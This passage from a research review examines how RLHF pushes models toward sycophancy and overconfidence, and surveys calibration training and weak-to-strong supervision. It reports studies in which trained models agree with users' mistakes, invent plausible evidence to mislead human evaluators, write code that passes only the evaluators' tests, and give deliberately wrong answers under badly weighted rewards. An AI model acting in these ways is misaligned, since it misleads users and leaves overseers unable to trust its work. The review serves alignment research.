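Their experiments used factual questions to which the user adds a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, training would push a model towards the user's mistake, even though correction had the higher average reward on most prompts.

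Next, Shapira and colleagues let a different model answer without these instructions and applied best-of-N. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model had scored it higher and less common on the others. The theory predicts this, but any other result would have been surprising because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. A version of the model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the preceding version, but this compares only one pair of models.

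The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may give higher scores to assertive wording with fewer hedges, so part of the apparent reward for agreement could be a reward for sounding sure.

### Correcting the reward

Their proposed repair subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

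λ = (1/β) × log(W₁ ÷ W₀), or zero if this is negative

The penalty multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by W₀/W₁. This makes the two groups' average weights equal, so agreeing answers return to their starting share. Theorem 6 shows that, among models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalized model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. *BiasReducer* (2026) later tested a related idea. Its edited rewards reduced both sycophancy and wordiness, in best-of-N and in policy training, while preserving answer quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), however, argues that removing one bias redirects the optimisation pressure to others.

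The larger difficulty is that the penalty applies only when the model agrees with a false belief, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Developers can list common misconceptions, but on a question nobody can check, they might penalize the model for agreeing with a user who is right.

### From agreement to confident wording

Theorem 1 holds for any bounded g, so g could also be 1 for an unhedged answer. But Shapira and colleagues study only agreement with false beliefs, so applying their theorem to unhedged answers is an inference that requires separate evidence that reward models score such answers higher. Fein and colleagues found this in all five reward models they tested, at least for wrong answers.

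In a hypothetical example, raters choose confident wording over hedged wording 52.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is log(0.525/0.475), or 0.10. If β is 20, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(20 × 0.10), or about 7.4. A starting model that gives confident answers 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. Training raises those odds to about 11 to 1, so the model gives confident answers about 92% of the time.

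| β | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of confident answers | 60% | 71% | 80% | 92% | 99.6% |

A β of 20 is typical. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a β between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and a model trained with a β of 10 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

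The 92% figure assumes that every confident answer scores exactly 0.10 more than every hedged one. In practice, rewards also vary with content, length and much else, so the highest-scoring answers may not be the confident ones. Training may also stop short of the optimum. But the gap may be larger than 0.10 by the time training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that standard pipelines magnify small quirks of the preference data in the reward model. Length is the best-documented case. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data.

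The same exponential also makes RLHF work with mediocre raters. If they recognise the right answer only 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41, and a β of 20 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 3,300. A starting model that was right 10% of the time would become right 99.7% of the time. Slocum and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, which removes random disagreement. Training also amplifies confident wording on such questions, but that confidence is usually justified. When no rater can judge the answer, right and wrong answers score the same, and the 0.10 for confident wording may be the only consistent difference left.

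Slocum and colleagues tried to reduce the overconfidence that this sharpening causes in token probabilities. They split the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near its starting point and one that keeps its answers varied. Adjusting the second part separately reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. But too much variety lowered the quality of the answers, probably in part because it also preserved the raters' random errors.

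### Overoptimisation

So far we have assumed that the reward model accurately reproduces raters' habits. Real reward models also make mistakes that raters would not, and training exploits those too. The result is called reward-model overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

In the standard demonstration, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. As optimisation against an imitation moved the language model further from its starting point, the score from the gold model rose and then fell, while the score from the imitation kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern with DPO and with methods that select among finished answers.

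Better reward models should reduce this problem, but they would reproduce the raters' shared errors more exactly. Experiments with a gold reward model also can't show whether training makes a model better at fooling people, because the gold model is correct by definition.

### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained it with PPO against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests,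 which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

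| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise does not come from the model failing different questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

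If these figures are typical, training partly determines f. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". A model with no idea of the answer does better to abstain when raters approve 41.0% of wrong answers, but abstaining is never the better choice when they approve 65.1%.

The evaluators seemed as careful after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540). In the passage task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. One incorrect program passed every evaluator-written test but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's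 first test.

Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. In the passage task, they more often assigned 100% confidence to wrong answers. These figures are hard to interpret because the bonus scheme was not a proper scoring rule. The researchers deliberately discouraged people from choosing 50%.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than it did with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, not PPO itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

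### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to extend this work and found problems in its code. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, cut to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and judged that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

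The model could rarely work out the answer, and its reward did not depend on the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They consider the missing text a serious bug that any developer would try to avoid, and note that Wen and colleagues' paper never discusses it. A list of training inputs in the paper's appendix does leave out the passage, but a reader could easily miss the implication. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that limited information was part of the design, since real raters cannot check everything either.

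Chandna and colleagues then fixed the passage task that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, training on approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

They also ran a version that kept the newer model but again removed the passage from the reward model's input and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that access to the passage produced most of the improvement. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, and that did not happen in this version. So the missing text alone can't explain the fall in accuracy they saw when they reran the original setup, although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to it in their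 summary. Their definition is also narrow, because a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to persuade.

The most important omission is that they did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers would fool people more or less often than before. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had the same missing passage, or on the programming task, where they found milder truncation. Roughly 30% of the programming problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Each run with full passages took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

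Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this is clear in theory and that the problem has already appeared in deployed products trained on users' reactions. But they argue that the experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in standard RLHF with hired annotators, and they think the reported effect sizes are probably much too large.

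That objection is convincing for questions where developers can supply the evidence, but the original setup is more informative about questions where they can't. It trained a model that usually lacked the information to answer, used a grader that couldn't check the answers, and required the model to pick A or B. The resulting arguments misled people who had three minutes with the full passage. A calibrated model would have said that it couldn't tell, but the format didn't allow that answer and the reward didn't encourage it.

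The mechanism does not depend on this experiment. Shapira and colleagues proved it for an exactly optimised model. The part of their proof that traces the gap back to raters also assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data. The size of the effect in ordinary training is still poorly measured. Stated confidence rose slightly after Leng and colleagues' ordinary PPO run, but this is weak evidence of the effect's size because confidence had almost no room to rise. A better measurement would repeat the human study with the repaired models and add an "I can't tell" option.

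## Does calibration learned on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

When questions have an answer key, a developer can score a model's confidence against the key instead of using raters. If the model also reports its confidence honestly on other questions, it may not matter much that raters can't judge those questions. Several groups have trained models this way. The method works very well on the training tasks and partly on new ones, but the new tasks also had answer keys.

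### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that confident falsehoods start in pre-training and persist because developers test finished models with right-or-wrong grading. They don't blame raters, and they point out that RLHF has reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions.

The pre-training half of the argument compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training data and half are errors, picked evenly from all E plausible errors. The task is to label each text valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test by labelling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

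Error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the share of the model's writing that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training data that does.

The proof treats the two sides of the cut-off separately. Above it, the test-taker wrongly accepts errors. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/E, so its share of the model's output is more than twice its share of the test. Below the cut-off, the test-taker wrongly rejects valid texts. If 30% of the training data lies there, these mistakes make up 15% of the test. When δ is small, about 30% of the model's output lies there too. Valid texts below the cut-off make up at most V/E of all output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest of that 30% is errors.

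Every birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid answers to errors (V/E) is tiny. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model can't tell the right date from the others and will nearly always be wrong if it names one. A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong, and a real model would probably know that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania.

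A small δ means the model is calibrated in how often it writes each kind of text, not in the confidence it states. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday would lose this kind of calibration but could still state its confidence accurately. Later training could therefore fix the problem, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers compare models by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

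### Telling the model the penalty

The 2025 paper proposes adding an instruction to each question to answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is the c introduced earlier, set so that answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

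Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would drop it. When the question announced a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped the other three models too.

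However, telling the models the penalty didn't make them answer accordingly. With a penalty of 3 or 9 and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results from prompts alone. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence score and added five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway to see what answer it had withheld.

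GPT-5 mini was tested on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. Without the extra instructions, it answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the instructions, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It abstained fairly selectively, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones.

The model wasn't calculating a threshold from the scoring rules, though. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. That should have raised the confidence needed to answer above 99%, but the share of wrong answers among those given stayed at about 42%. They also tried awarding 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer. Abstaining was always the better choice under that rule, yet the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers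 it could have given. The instructions seem to have made it more cautious in general rather than taught it to apply a threshold.

### Paying for honest confidence

Training can do what instructions can't. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and a program checks the answer. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

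Reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

The second part is the Brier score, whose expected value we worked out earlier. With p as the chance of being right, substituting it gives:

Expected reward = p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right, so accuracy and calibration improve together. With an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the model gets 0.49 on average if it reports 70% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. If it works harder and finds an answer that is 90% likely to be right, it can get 0.81 on average by reporting 90%.

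The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the reward were the Brier score alone, the model could name a city it knew to be wrong, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens. On the easier problems in one maths collection, a 3-billion-parameter model got 95% right when trained only for correctness, but 0.03% right when trained only on the Brier score.

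Doubling the weight of the Brier part causes a less obvious problem. The expected reward for an honest report becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so on hard questions the model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. In some of these runs the model wrote "Unknown" with zero confidence. The doubled weight did almost no harm on one set of maths questions, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on another, so a developer could easily miss the problem by testing on the wrong task.

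The exam rule and RLCR are closely related. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model directly on the rule, with a random t in each prompt. But the model abstained about equally often whatever t was, and it declined too many questions even when t was 0 and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

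So they had the model state a confidence q instead, and had a program abstain for it whenever q was below t. They rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which keeps the threshold at t. Then they averaged the reward over every t from 0 to 1. The average is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. These are the RLCR rewards, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². RLCR therefore in effect trains a model on Kalai and colleagues' exam at every threshold at once. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from constants, every reward that never favours a deliberately wrong answer or a dishonest confidence is a weighted average of this kind.

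RLCR greatly improves calibration on the tasks used in training. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked evidence it needed to answer. Training for correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.37 and accuracy of 63.0%, while RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and accuracy of 62.1%. On maths, ECE was 0.26 with correctness alone and 0.10 with RLCR.

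### The same reward with a rater

The proof behind RLCR applies to any yes-or-no verdict, including a rater's. If approval replaces correctness and a is the chance that the rater approves the answer, as in the earlier derivation, the expected reward becomes a² − (q − a)². The model then does best by giving the answer most likely to be approved and stating the chance of approval.

Suppose the model's evidence gives Nouakchott a 70% chance of being correct and Nouadhibou 30%, but raters approve Nouakchott 50% of the time and Nouadhibou 60% of the time. Naming Nouakchott earns an average reward of at most 0.25, while naming Nouadhibou earns 0.36. The model therefore names Nouadhibou and reports 60% confidence, twice what its evidence supports. A developer who checked that confidence against the raters' verdicts would find the model perfectly calibrated.

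RLCR is a better rule than PPO-M or PPO-C because it is proper, but a proper rule only makes the model's confidence more accurate about whatever the grader's verdict measures. Tan and colleagues warn that noise in grading may affect a model's confidence even when the grader is a program. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA grader required an exact match with the answer key, so it would mark a correct answer wrong if it was worded differently. The ECE of 0.03 therefore measures how well the model's confidence predicts a match with the key.

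### What carries over to new tasks

RLCR is useful for uncheckable questions only if its effects extend beyond the training data. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models, without further training, on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and two kinds of maths. The separate classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

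| Training | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Six new sets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's discrimination carried over almost completely. Its AUROC was 0.69 on the trained task and 0.68 on the new ones, so its confidence could still help a user decide which answers to look up. Its calibration carried over much less well. Its ECE on the new tasks was 0.21, which is half that of the untrained model but seven times RLCR's own ECE on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues describe the calibration error on new tasks as often high in absolute terms.

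The separate classifier cut ECE on the new sets nearly as much as RLCR but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, possibly because the RLCR model works out its answer and its confidence together. The RLCR model also analyzes its uncertainty in writing before giving a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, ECE on the new sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still well below the 0.46 of the model trained for correctness alone.

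In Wu and colleagues' results, the gain shrinks as questions get harder. They trained only on competition maths, then tested on two years of AIME, an American maths competition, on a harder set called BeyondAIME, and on SimpleQA. "Error" below is a smoothed version of ECE. The last column uses confidence estimates from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward.

| Test set | Accuracy | Error before training | Error after | AUROC after | Critic's error |
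|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76% | 0.330 | 0.032 | 0.955 | 0.070 |
| AIME 2025 | 62% | 0.450 | 0.077 | 0.951 | 0.042 |
| BeyondAIME | 40% | 0.632 | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.061 |
| SimpleQA | 6% | 0.821 | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.665 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the last row that a model can learn calibration separately from knowledge. The results partly support this. AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.561 before training, so the model did more than lower its confidence across the board. But if the trained model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on SimpleQA was still about 52%, while only 6% of its answers were right. At least 40% of its answers were wrong and given with at least 50% confidence. Its Brier score was 0.341, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which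 was 0.451, but the comparison mostly shows how badly calibrated Gemini 2.5 Pro was on these questions.

The critic's results show the risk of judging transfer from nearby tasks. It was much better calibrated than the stated confidence on BeyondAIME, so a developer who tested only there would have chosen it, but it was much worse on SimpleQA.

### Why the level is harder to transfer than the order

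One likely explanation is that the right confidence for an answer depends on the model's overall accuracy, which varies by task. Suppose some internal signal is three times as common before right answers as before wrong ones. If the model is right half the time in training, an answer with that signal is 75% likely to be right, and RLCR trains the model to report 75% confidence. On a new task where the model is right only 6% of the time, an answer with the same signal is about 16% likely to be right. A model that still reports 75% is far too confident, even though its confidence scores still rank its answers usefully. The maths-trained model shows roughly this pattern, with calibration error rising as accuracy falls.

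A developer could correct a model's overall level of confidence using a few hundred labelled questions from the new task, but uncheckable questions have no labels. Models may well be wrong often on these questions, and if so, we should expect them to be overconfident.

Tan and colleagues' work suggests a partial safeguard. All their well-behaved rewards favour honest reporting, but some penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size, and models trained on those tended to be less overconfident. A developer who expected overconfidence on new tasks could choose such a reward to leave some margin. However, Tan and colleagues measured this effect only on the kinds of questions they trained on, and the most cautious reward cut accuracy on the easy problems in one maths collection from 53% to 33%.

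More varied training questions may not solve another problem. On a checkable question, being right and matching the key are the same thing unless the key is wrong, so training can't teach the model whether its confidence should describe the chance of being right or the chance of matching the key. A model that is well calibrated on trivia could have learned either. Asked about a Linear A tablet, it might report the chance that its reading is true or the chance that specialists would accept it. Christiano and colleagues' two reporters pose the same problem.

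### Matching the model's own consistency

One kind of training target doesn't need an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) aims for "faithful calibration", meaning that a model's stated confidence should match how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, whether or not that answer is right.

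Their training rewards stated confidence for being close to this consistency, with smaller rewards for correctness and ordinary calibration. The new ingredient is a second judgment. The model also predicts what share of its confidence statements will turn out to be faithful, and the accuracy of that prediction is:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

When a response is more faithful than the average of those sampled for the same question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. If the model also predicted its own performance perfectly, Z is 1 and that part of the signal doubles.

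The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten sets of questions, from obscure facts to competition maths. Their faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for a Qwen model of the same size. Without the second judgment, the scores were 0.77 and 0.51. Training on maths word problems instead of PopQA gave 0.80 and 0.81, so this skill seems to carry over well.

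That makes sense, because consistency is a property of the model and can be measured as easily on a question about Linear A as on one about capitals. A developer could also train on uncheckable questions by dropping the parts of the reward that need an answer key. Liu and colleagues' tests showed that each part of the reward mattered, so dropping some would probably make the training less effective.

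But consistency is a weak guide to truth in the cases that worry us. A model that names Nouadhibou in all 50 samples and claims to be certain is perfectly faithful, even if that answer is wrong. Training that rewards the best answer also pushes samples towards agreement, so a faithful model would pass the resulting overconfidence on to the user. Faithful calibration would stop a model from sounding sure when its samples disagree, which is the fault DeVilling describes, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

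### Scoring the reader's forecast

In most of this work, the model gives one answer and one confidence number. Real replies run to several paragraphs and contain many claims, and readers use them to answer questions the model was never given. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

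In training, the model writes a passage that may include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Another language model, simulating a reader of the passage, then assigns probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is based on a proper scoring rule applied to the probability the reader gave the true answer, and doesn't depend on whether the reader liked the passage.

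Suppose a passage about Mauritania's coast calls Nouadhibou the capital without qualification. A reader who believes it might give Nouadhibou 99% and Nouakchott, the actual capital, 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, the passage scores log(0.01), or about −4.6. A passage that left the reader evenly split between the two cities would score about −0.7. Approval rewards a falsehood for being persuasive, whereas the logarithmic rule gives it a lower score the more persuasive it is.

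Band and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way. In tests with simulated and human readers, it was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy and about as accurate. The gains carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies. The method's reward doesn't depend on the rater's taste, but it still requires an answer key to check which forecasts were right.

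### Answers that arrive later

Forecasts are a useful middle case between checkable and uncheckable questions. A developer can store a model's forecasts until events settle them, or ask it about events that happened after its training data ended. Either way, the outcome replaces the rater, and RLCR or Band and colleagues' method applies without change. A good record on such questions is also better evidence than a good record on trivia, because the model could not have memorised the answers.

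However, forecasts supply labels slowly and unevenly. A ten-year forecast takes ten years to score, so training would rely heavily on questions that close within weeks. Questions also need clear outcomes, which favours "Will the bank raise rates in March?" over "Will the policy work?" Outcomes are also correlated. To tell whether a model's 70% forecasts come true 70% or 60% of the time, a developer needs roughly 90 independent forecasts. A thousand forecasts that all depend on whether there is a recession may contain less information than 90 independent ones.

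Khaitan and colleagues' list of open conjectures was a forecast of this kind, since nobody knew which ones the model could settle. The model was far too optimistic. Modern models are trained heavily on checkable maths, so the result suggests that such training alone doesn't produce calibrated forecasts about research. It's unclear whether this model's training rewarded calibration, so the result isn't direct evidence against RLCR.

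### Evidence without a key

Every test set in these studies had known answers, so the "new" questions were new to the training but could be checked. There are still ways to learn something about questions that no one can check.

Some calibration errors can be detected without an answer key. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question, averaged the confidence the model gave to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. A model that gives three incompatible readings of a Linear A tablet 60%, 50% and 40% must be overconfident about at least one of them, even if no one knows the correct reading. For the RLCR model, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA and went above it on new tasks, though by less than for the model trained on correctness alone. The check therefore found a problem on the same kind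 of tasks where ECE was also worse. It is only a minimum standard, because a model that knew nothing could pass it by giving each of three readings 33%.

A developer can also withhold answer keys that do exist during training. Suppose experts sort questions into those whose answers take a minute, a day or a month to check. The developer trains on the one-minute questions and measures calibration on the rest. If the calibration error stays flat from a minute to a month, there is some reason to expect it to stay low on questions that take slightly longer to check, but not if it climbs as it did from AIME to BeyondAIME. The model should also be right equally often in each group, because otherwise a change in accuracy could look like a failure of transfer.

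Whether calibration carries over from facts to judgments is harder to test, because there is no answer key to withhold for questions like whether a contract clause is fair or whether a historian has weighed the sources properly. The nearest substitute is to have the model forecast the verdict of a panel of specialists who have plenty of time. Their false-approval rate should be lower than an ordinary rater's, but it won't be zero, and a model that forecasts their verdicts perfectly will share their mistakes.

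## Can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor without inheriting its errors?

When questions have no answer key, developers still have labels from people who may be wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision uses such labels to train a model more capable than whoever supplied them. This could work if the model already learned most of what it needs in pre-training, so that the labels only have to show it which task to do. For example, a rater who gets a third of capitals wrong still makes it clear that the task is to name capitals. But the model may instead learn to name the city this rater would name.

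### Small models in place of raters

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the rater. They fine-tuned the small model on half of a dataset with true labels, then had it label the other half. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes, and trained another copy of the larger model on the true labels to measure what it could do with perfect supervision. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned a ten-million-fold range in pre-training compute.

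Their measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on true labels.

In one of their experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of test images right. The student, built on a newer network pretrained without image labels, reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on true ones. Its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A smaller student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at about 58%, because its ceiling with true labels was only 63.7%. A high PGR can therefore reflect a student's low ceiling.

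The main experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or science answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | An extra "confidence loss" |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
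| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra text-prediction training on the same conversations, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The reward-modelling result matters most here, because a reward model predicts human approval. Burns and colleagues leave open why that result was poor. Which reply a labeller preferred may be a less definite concept than whether a review is positive, and the disagreements among InstructGPT's labellers are some evidence for this.

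The "true" labels in this task were also raters' choices. A student with a PGR of 100% would have predicted approval as well as a model trained directly on those choices, and would have shared any habits the raters had in common. The experiment tested whether a student can recover human preferences from a weak supervisor's imperfect labels, not whether it can avoid human mistakes.

### Letting the student disagree

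A student that keeps training on weak labels gradually learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, but finding that moment requires true labels.

Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for holding to its own answer:

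Loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, weak label) + α × CE(f, student's own answer)

Here f is the probability that the student assigns to "yes". CE is cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty from earlier, which is lowest when f equals the target. The weak label is the supervisor's probability of "yes". The student's own answer is f rounded to 1 or 0, with the cut-off set so that half the examples in each batch become 1. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

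Together, the two terms train the student towards a single target, (1 − α) times the weak label plus α times the student's own answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" 30% and the student gives it 70%. With α = 0.75 and the student's answer counted as a full "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student down towards 30%, but this loss pushes it up towards 82.5%.

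The median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases its answers matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and its rounding rule is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

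### More accurate, but calibrated?

A student can become much more accurate than its supervisor and yet much worse calibrated. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, states 60% confidence every time and makes its mistakes at random. It is perfectly calibrated. On questions where the student can recognise the right answer, the supervisor's labels give that answer a probability of 60% when the supervisor is right and 40% when it is wrong, which averages 52%. A student that fits this average will pick the right answer every time, repeating none of the supervisor's mistakes, but it will be extremely underconfident because it gives that answer a probability of only 52%.

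With the confidence loss and α = 0.75, the student's probability becomes 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.75, or 88%, which makes it much less underconfident about an answer that is always right. But the same arithmetic gives 88% on questions where the student does little better than guessing and is right 55% of the time, so it becomes overconfident there. If training reaches the optimum with this α, every prediction ends up above 75% or below 25%, and differences within each of those groups come only from the supervisor's labels, not from what the student knows.

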